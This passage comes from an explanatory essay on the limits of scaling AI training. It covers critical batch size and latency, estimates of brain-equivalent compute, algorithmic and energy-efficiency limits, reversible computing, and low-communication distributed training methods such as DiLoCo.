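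Measuring this takes many training runs. Developers normally reduce the size of the adjustments on a schedule that ends with the run, so a result measured halfway through would be misleading. For each batch size, Bergsma and colleagues therefore trained separate models on different amounts of text and fitted a curve of loss against the amount of text. They used these curves to work out how much text each batch size needs to reach the same loss, then fitted the equations to the results.

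In these results, the critical batch size grew with the square root of the amount of training data, a relationship Epoch AI's design relies on, and showed no dependence on the number of parameters. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found nearly the same growth, with an exponent of 0.47. They used a different training method and a stricter definition of critical batch size, which allows only 20% extra data, so the agreement is good evidence for the trend.

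In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, batch size grows more slowly, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows a batch 2.2 times as large. The same increase means ten times as much data and so, under the square-root rule, a batch about 3.2 times as large. This difference accounts for the higher threshold of 3 × 10³⁰ in the table. Putting the square-root rule into the paper's formula for the latency wall, with the same assumptions about depth, moves the wall from 2 × 10³¹ to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. The last row of the table is harder to defend, because it relies on a formula from DeepSeek in which batches grow faster than Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest.

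The square-root rule has a weakness too, because Bergsma and colleagues took their training text from a collection of 627 billion tokens and Epoch AI's design extrapolates the rule to more than 3,000 times as many tokens.

A different training method might also change the critical batch size. Second-order optimisers use information about how the gradient changes, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think these optimisers could allow much larger batches if they became practical at this scale. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, covers second-order optimisers and critical batch size together.

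Researchers know less about how many layers a model of a given size needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on this, so they inferred a trend from the models in one 2022 study. The number of layers in those models grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27. If wide, shallow models worked as well as deep ones, both thresholds would rise.

### The forecast two years later

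In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the first threshold, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in about three years. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, is estimated to have used about a twentieth of that. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, runs would reach the threshold in about two more years. It could take longer, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No known run has been large enough to test the forecast directly, but several of its assumptions are already out of date.

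#### Larger groups of fast-linked chips

The simulated H100s came in groups of eight, while a Blackwell rack joins 72 chips with fast links. The paper's formula for the bandwidth limit treats each group as one large chip. With the GB300's specifications in 16-bit arithmetic and the same 4-million-token batch and 100 layers, the formula puts the first threshold near 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times the H100's. By the paper's estimate, delay also starts to reduce utilisation at about that point, so more bandwidth alone wouldn't raise the threshold much further.

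The threshold varies with the fourth power of the speed of the links between racks. The GB200 racks in Epoch AI's design have half the GB300's bandwidth per chip, so the formula gives a threshold of about 2 × 10²⁹ for them.

Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, also found that slower links within racks would greatly increase the time spent waiting for data. They considered a model with about 100 trillion parameters, trained on 1.67 million GB200 chips split between the east and west coasts of the United States. With an ideal network, waiting for data would take up 5% of each training step for a dense model and 20% for a mixture of experts. If the links within racks were only as fast as those between racks, these shares would rise to more than 40% and 75%.

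Their calculation leaves out the time the pipeline spends filling and emptying. The dense model has 134 pipeline stages and 696 copies, and each stage works on one sequence of 32,000 tokens at a time. Keeping every stage of every copy busy takes at least 134 × 696 sequences, or about 3 billion tokens per batch. That is nearly three times Epoch's estimate of the critical batch size for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, so 5% is probably too optimistic.

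#### Sparse models and bigger batches

It is unclear whether sparsity raises or lowers the threshold. Each expert processes only part of the batch, so its multiplications are smaller and less efficient. In the paper's formula, a model with 16 experts per layer, one of them active for each token, has a threshold 16 times lower than a dense model's, unless it can also use larger batches. A batch four times larger would make up the difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their simulations that sparse models can use such batches, but had no measurements to support this. With that assumption, the simulated threshold for sparse models on H100s is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

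Batches have already grown beyond what the paper assumed. In its full simulation, a dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has a batch of about 27 million tokens. DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for V3, a far smaller run, although V3 is sparse. This doesn't prove that the critical batch size is that high, since a developer can choose to exceed it and use more data.

#### Longer runs

Both thresholds grow with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could be nine times larger than a three-month one before reaching the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

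There is an economic reason to expect this growth to stop. A developer with a fixed finish date gets more computing time by starting earlier, but has to use older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 a year and computing per dollar by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 4. The value of a run that lasts *t* years is then proportional to *t* divided by 4 to the power *t*, which is greatest at about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

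*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an earlier version of this model with past training runs. The lengths of those runs are consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the data doesn't support the model's account of how developers decide when to start and stop a run. Nine months may therefore be a reasonable limit even if the model's explanation for it is wrong.

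#### Reinforcement learning

The thresholds apply to computation that has to happen in sequence. They exclude the attempts that copies of a model write during reinforcement learning, which take up a growing share of compute. If a run used 10²⁹ FLOP and spent three-quarters of it on writing attempts, only 2.5 × 10²⁸ would go into updates. Total compute is therefore becoming a worse guide to how close a run is to the limit. However, reinforcement learning has its own delays because memory bandwidth limits how fast each copy can write.

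The latency wall also depends on every update waiting for the previous one to finish everywhere. Low-communication training, which Google DeepMind (2026) has tested, drops that requirement.

### How Epoch AI's design fits above the first threshold

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, two and a half times the first threshold. The biggest reason the two analyses are compatible is batch size. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each update can take 4.8 seconds. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run would need 500 million updates in 100 days, or one every 17 milliseconds, which is impossible over the ring network because its delay is 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI's design also uses racks of 72 chips instead of groups of eight.

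Epoch AI acknowledges that communication within each site is difficult but treats it as already solved. Its design takes the 30% utilisation figure from much smaller past runs, so the design is not evidence that utilisation would stay that high in a larger run.

The assumption is still plausible. An average site would have about 160,000 chips and process about 48 million tokens per update. Meta has already run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs, and recent large models use batches of tens of millions of tokens. But nobody has shown that a site of this size could handle a model with 72 trillion parameters. When Epoch wrote the design, the largest model whose training details it knew of had 2 trillion.

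A run at its critical batch size also uses twice as much text as it would need with small batches, and utilisation doesn't measure the extra computation. About half of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore be extra computation needed to use so many chips at once. A single campus with the same number of chips and the same batch size would need it too.

A smaller batch of about 230 million tokens would probably be better. The run would then need about 20% more text than the minimum instead of 100% more. The sites would exchange gradients more often, which would add about 22% to the computing time if none of the exchange overlapped with computation. The run would reach the same loss in about 30% less time. But this works only if the chips inside each site stay as busy with a fifth as much text per update, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt.

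### A test of the limit

A single utilisation figure can't show whether data movement is limiting a run. Epoch AI reports that utilisation in past training runs has ranged from 17% to 55%. A developer can raise utilisation by using an oversized batch, which keeps the chips busy with text that adds little to training. Meta's goodput figures for Prometheus can't show whether data movement is the limit either, because they don't measure how fast a run makes progress.

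In a better test, the developer would train the same model on different numbers of the same chip. They would keep the batch at its critical size and look for the fastest way to divide the model among the chips each time. If doubling the chips halves the time per update, data movement isn't yet a limit. If the time falls by only about 40%, bandwidth is the limit, and if it hardly falls at all, delay is. A few minutes of training with each number of chips would be enough.

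The developer would also have to measure how the number of updates needed to reach a given loss changes as batch size grows. If larger batches no longer reduce that number, the critical batch size is the limit, and faster links would help only by shortening each update. This measurement requires complete training runs, but researchers can do them on small models and extrapolate, as Bergsma and colleagues did.

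## The view that a superintelligence could run on far less hardware

Both previous views assume that a more capable system needs a larger training run. People who doubt this usually point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 84 million brains. If 20 watts is enough for human intelligence, today's data centres may be so large only because current AI methods are inefficient, and a developer with better methods might need neither 23 sites nor a 10-gigawatt campus.

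### How much arithmetic would match a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) tries to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Nobody can measure the brain's own computation in FLOP/s, because neurons don't multiply and add numbers the way chips do. Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

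Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on the signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so spikes reach synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. In a simple model, each arrival nudges the receiving neuron by a certain amount, which takes about one FLOP to compute. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per arrival, in case the real process is more complicated, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation. Learning and the brain's other signals probably don't add much, partly because many of these processes are slower.

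A summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this range with the results of other methods:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, compared with an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
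| Communication in the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The visual cortex row shows how rough these methods are. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed. Carlsmith then makes what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the brain this task occupies and how much more computing the classifier would need to be as good as a person.

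Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. One very detailed model of a single neuron, scaled up to a whole brain, would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. But he was estimating an amount that would be enough, so the minimum could be lower.

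### One chip and one brain

According to Nvidia, its new Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the chip's power draw at about 1.8 kilowatts. Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt site to hold 40,000 of these chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the site's equipment. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip does the arithmetic of 4 to 17 brains and, with its share of that equipment, uses as much power as 125 brains.

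In 8-bit arithmetic, the brain is then about 7 times as efficient as the chip. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would be 700 times as efficient, but if it performs only 10¹³, the chip would be 14 times as efficient as the brain.

Colossus 2 can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 1.5 million brains, if each brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it uses nearly 60 times as much energy per operation. Multiplied together, these two factors give the 84-million-fold difference in power between Colossus 2 and one brain. The amount of arithmetic is by far the larger factor, so the argument from the brain is mainly about algorithms. Better chips would save some power, but most of the possible saving would have to come from needing less arithmetic.

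### Objections to the argument from the brain

A computer that can do as much computation as a brain still needs a program as good as the brain's, and neuroscience is far from supplying one. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. He also cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processes information.

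Developers don't have to copy the brain, though. Training can produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand, and today's AI systems were made this way. The brain is evidence that an efficient program exists, but we can't infer from it whether training will find one, or how soon.

A superintelligence would need memory as well as arithmetic. One Rubin chip could do the arithmetic, but if each synapse takes one byte, storing a brain's synapses would fill the memory of about 350 to 3,500 chips, which would draw 0.9 to 9 megawatts. An AI system may not need to store that much, however. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters, at most a hundredth of the number of synapses in a brain.

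A brain learns while it runs, so its 20 watts cover training as well as running. This is a reply to another objection, that the 20 watts only run a mind, while the largest sites exist to train one. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image and took a billion times as much to train. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a 30-year-old's brain has used about 10²⁴ FLOP for running and learning combined, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A single Rubin chip at 40% utilisation could do that much 8-bit arithmetic in four and a half years. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain's 30-year total would be only about a ninth of Astra's.

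The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have stored much of what an adult knows. This weakens the objection that evolution had already done most of the training. Evolution did find the brain's way of learning, though, and a developer would have to find something equivalent, which would take an unknown amount of work. If the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is about right, a way of learning that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP is possible.

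A harder objection to answer is that all these figures are for human ability, and nobody knows how much more computation a mind well beyond that would need. One reply is that a large site could run many human-level systems at once, and a million expert-level copies that worked well together might count as a superintelligent system. Colossus 2 has enough computing power for about 1.5 million human-level systems at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 15,000 at 10¹⁷, or one at 10²¹. But this reply supports only the weaker claim that existing sites are big enough, not the claim that far less hardware would do.

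A better reply is that the brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. Carlsmith notes that evolution had to keep brains small and limit their energy use, and couldn't redesign them from scratch. Engineers have more freedom and can use signals much faster than a neuron's. This makes it plausible that a system could exceed human ability on modest hardware, but it doesn't establish how much hardware would be needed.

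### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Better methods have kept reducing the compute needed for the same result, as one would expect if current methods are wasteful, though estimates of the rate differ widely. An often-cited 2024 study found that the training compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and found a somewhat faster rate.

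Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the paper's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, finds the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute and fits a line to how that amount fell over time. Fits like this often rest on a handful of models, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

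Controlled experiments give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every size they tested. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute for an easy target and a twenty-ninth for a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 a year. Epoch AI notes that this extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute.

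If the largest savings in computation from better algorithms appear only in large training runs, a developer with a small machine can't benefit from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the gain from better chips over the same time.

Better data has also reduced the compute needed for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods of different years with the public text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The overall rate was 1.57-fold a year, for training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same crawl of the web, so this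 source of savings is finite. Careful selection may also matter less for large models.

The cost of running models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score drops 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this comes mostly from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one that someone has to build first.

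The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates is used. Cutting Astra's training compute to 10²⁴ FLOP without losing ability would take about three years at 10-fold a year, nine at 2.1-fold and fifteen at 1.57-fold, if the trend lasted that long. However, all of these rates were measured for abilities that some model already has. Developers have used the savings to build more capable models, and their largest training runs have kept growing. The first superintelligent system could therefore need an enormous training run even if a later one of equal ability needed very little compute.

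### How much energy an operation needs

A developer could also keep the same amount of arithmetic and spend less energy on each operation. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for one kind of operation, which is erasing a bit. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the number of possible states falls from two to one. Entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *W* is the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat *Q* raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature *T* by *Q*/*T*, which gives

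*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this minimum, known as Landauer's bound, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

A 10-gigawatt site with a peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, about 170 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit. The comparison is misleading because one FLOP involves many bit operations. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, a circuit combines each bit of one with each bit of the other, which takes 16 AND gates, and then adds up the results. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts 368 transistors for this, and an 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many. Most of the gates lose information, as an AND gate does when it turns two bits into one. Carlsmith estimates that 20 watts at Landauer's bound would allow about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with current multiplier designs, or 2 ×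 10⁻¹⁸ joules per FLOP. The site uses 250,000 times as much.

A real chip can't get close even to that. Random thermal motion would keep flipping bits held by so little energy, so reliable switching takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Chips also have to charge the wires between their transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu add up the two costs for conventional chips, known as CMOS:

*E* = *Q*s × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

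*E* is the energy per FLOP, *Q*s is the energy per transistor switch, and *N* is the number of switches, each of which charges one wire. *C* is a wire's capacitance per unit of length, *L* is its average length, and *V* is the voltage. Smaller transistors have shorter wires, but capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed since 2007. The formula's best estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for number format. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

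| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, Landauer's bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching one transistor, limit for conventional chips | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One 8-bit FLOP, limit for conventional chips | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One FLOP in a brain, if it is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One 8-bit FLOP, Rubin chip alone | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One 8-bit FLOP, 10-gigawatt site with cooling | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
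| Reading 8 bits from memory outside the processor | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At the limit for conventional chips, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take less than one watt, and the arithmetic of the whole 10-gigawatt site would take about 17 megawatts. It is therefore physically possible for ordinary chips to become as efficient as a brain, at least in arithmetic. But reading an 8-bit number from memory already takes about 80 times as much energy as one FLOP at the 10-gigawatt site, and it would take nearly 50,000 times as much if arithmetic reached the limit and memory didn't improve. A chip would then have to use each number it read tens of thousands of times to benefit fully from the more efficient arithmetic.

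Chips would have to become about 120 times more efficient than Rubin to reach the limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two rates at which leading chips become more efficient, about 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. At those rates, chips would reach the limit in 14 to 19 years. Progress may well be slower, because part of the past gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, and there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin performs only about 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which came out in 2022.

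### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. A Toffoli gate, which loses none, takes three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged, so the operation can be undone. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle, such a computer could use arbitrarily little energy per operation.

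Engineers approximate this with adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually and recover much of the energy that a normal chip turns into heat. The main drawback is speed. According to *RENESIS* (2026), speed falls roughly in proportion to energy use, so a circuit that uses a tenth of the energy per operation also runs at about a tenth of the speed. Reversible circuits also need extra lines to carry intermediate results, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that a converted chip will take up more area than the original.

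At recent prices, reversible chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Cutting the energy by 90% would save $2,700, but it would take ten chips to do the work of one, adding $270,000 if each cost the same. Reversible chips would make sense only if they became very cheap or electricity became very scarce. The technology is also at an early stage. *RENESIS* describes software that turns an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one, a basic tool engineers would need before they could design a reversible accelerator.

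### The ultimate limits

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of any computer, reversible or not. A system with average energy *E* takes at least *πħ*/2*E* seconds to change to a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations per second. For one kilogram of matter, Lloyd takes *E* to be the entire mass-energy, *mc*², and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The mathematician Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of *mc*²/*h*, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. Critics said that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

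No practical computer comes anywhere near these limits, because nearly all of its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. To use all its energy, Lloyd's computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Even with only one error in 10¹⁰ operations, correcting the errors would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the sun gives off. The quantum limit hardly matters at the scale of a data centre, since a single joule in the logic gates would allow 6 × 10³³ bit operations per second.

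## Can distant sites train one model while exchanging little data?

Better methods could also reduce the data that sites exchange. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, every site sends gradients for all 72 trillion parameters at every update, which requires links of 6 petabits per second. Low-communication training needs far less bandwidth because each site makes many updates on its own between exchanges. But these updates differ from those a single large site would make, so the finished model may be worse.

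### DiLoCo

Most current work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All *M* sites start with the same parameters, *θ*. Each site trains its own copy for *H* steps on different text, using an ordinary training method called the inner optimiser and a batch that is 1/*M* of the total. Site *m* then has parameters *θ*ₘ, and it works out how far they have moved:

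Δₘ = *θ* − *θ*ₘ

The sites average these differences to get Δ. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient:

*v* ← 0.9 × *v* + Δ

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* × (Δ + 0.9 × *v*)

Here *v*, the momentum, is a running total in which older changes gradually fade, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Every site copies the new *θ* and starts another round. With *η* = 1 and no momentum, the new *θ* would be the average of the sites' parameters. Momentum keeps *θ* moving in directions it has moved in before, and the DiLoCo researchers found that it gave much better models than plain averaging.

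Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues mostly used *H* = 30 steps per round. The original DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Charles and colleagues note that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for DiLoCo rests mainly on experiments.

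### Smaller and steadier exchanges

In the original method, the links sit unused for *H* steps and then carry the whole model at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times. With 24 fragments and *H* = 24, the sites send one fragment per step. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a step or two later, which hardly affects the model if the delay is short. They also send each value as 4 bits instead of 16.

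With these changes, Epoch AI's design would need about a twentieth of the capacity of one fibre pair, instead of 120 pairs. Each step would send 3 trillion values, or 12 terabits, and the transfer could take the full 4.8 seconds, which requires about 2.5 terabits per second in each direction.

Compressing the exchanged values too far harms training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens at several levels of compression. Reducing each value from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but reducing it to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

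*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites exchanging DiLoCo updates with a hub over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. On a model with only 22,000 parameters, sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 let each wavelength of light carry three times as many values. Training still worked when 2% of the exchanges were missed, whereas engineers normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time. Relaxing that standard raised capacity by only another 6%, so almost all of the benefit came from sending fewer bits. At Reddy's rate of 158 billion values per second per wavelength, Epoch AI's design would need about four wavelengths.

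Errors in some bits harm training much more than errors in others. In Reddy's format, each block of 32 values shares one scale, which sets how large those values are. A language model with 70 million parameters trained normally when 1% of the other bits were wrong, but an error rate of one in a million among the scale bits ended the run.

Rounding errors can also build up. When the hub applied exact updates to its copy of the small model and the sites applied 4-bit versions, the copies drifted apart, and after 640 rounds the loss was 86% higher. Having the hub apply the same rounded updates as the sites eliminated this increase and added no overhead.

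Reddy's figures of 5 bits and 2% come from the 22,000-parameter model, and the test used no real fibre. The 70-million-parameter model worked with one bit per value, but only over 340 rounds of early training, when its loss was still falling fast. Douillard and colleagues measured an 83% penalty, which suggests that a larger model needs more than one bit per value by the end of a longer run, though they used a different rounding method.

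### Sites that don't wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo solves the bandwidth problem but still trains in lockstep, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes the lockstep by dividing the accelerators into independent groups called learners. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared copy of the model and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than accelerators.

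Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It collects the fragment from those learners, combines their changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Each learner overwrites its copy of the fragment when the new one arrives. A learner that has been down for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one before resuming, and the healthy one keeps training during the copy.

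In most of the experiments the quorum was a single learner. The syncer would then often act on one learner's work just before the others finished theirs, so it also allows a grace window, a short extra wait for latecomers. The wait costs nothing as long as it fits into the time available:

slack = *τ* × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

*τ* is the number of steps a fragment may spend in transit, which was 2 in these experiments. If each step takes 1 second, reaching the quorum takes 0.3 seconds and synchronisation takes 0.5 seconds, the slack is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2 seconds. The syncer can spend part of that time waiting.

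The syncer gives each learner a weight equal to the tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps therefore gets four times the weight.

Douillard and colleagues tested the grace window with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPU chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, that share rose to 100%, but the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

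### Chip failures

Douillard and colleagues simulated machines in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. Conventional training without elasticity stops each time. Elastic training drops the group of chips that contains the failed one and continues with the rest, but the whole machine has to pause while it reconfigures. The table gives the simulated goodput, or share of time spent on useful steps:

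| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A failure interrupts only the learner it happens in. Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips therefore reach 88%, the same as a single elastic machine with 150,000.

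The assumed rate of one failure per chip per year is deliberately harsh. Meta's best figure for its Muse Wonder runs is one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, or about one per chip every six years. At that rate, the 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's design would fail about as often as 600,000 simulated ones. Elastic training would then achieve roughly 69% and eight learners 94%. This gap is smaller than in the headline comparison of 88% with 58% or 27%, but the gain would still be worthwhile on a machine that costs over $200 billion.

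These large machines were hypothetical. The researchers generated a timeline of failures for each one and used it to calculate the goodput. They then replayed the failures in real training runs on about a thousand chips to see how the interruptions affected the model.

The bandwidth comparison also comes from a simulation, in which a 5-billion-parameter model is trained across eight sites with one-second steps. For the chips to spend 95% of their time computing, conventional training needs links of 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second with 16-bit values and 0.84 with 4-bit values, so most of the saving comes from exchanging data less often and during computation.

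### What Google actually trained

The quality scores come from real models. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, both conventionally and with Decoupled DiLoCo using eight learners. The conventionally trained model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on vision tests. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 and 58.8 without failures, and 69.8 and 58.6 with the failures of a 1.2-million-chip machine. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters scored about the same with both methods.

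Differences this small are probably noise. But in shorter runs with models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo's vision average was lower at every size, by 0.8 to 2.1 points, which may be a real weakness that more training removes. With the 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo went from slightly behind on both averages to slightly ahead when the researchers extended training from 26 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens.

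The paper's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, is the one Google trained over real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), reports that eight learners in four regions of the United States trained it over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange of data fitted within a single computing step.

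Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, though Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth. They report speed for the 12-billion-parameter run, so the evidence on quality comes from the smaller models and the evidence on failures at large scale from simulation.

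### Why more sites could mean a worse model

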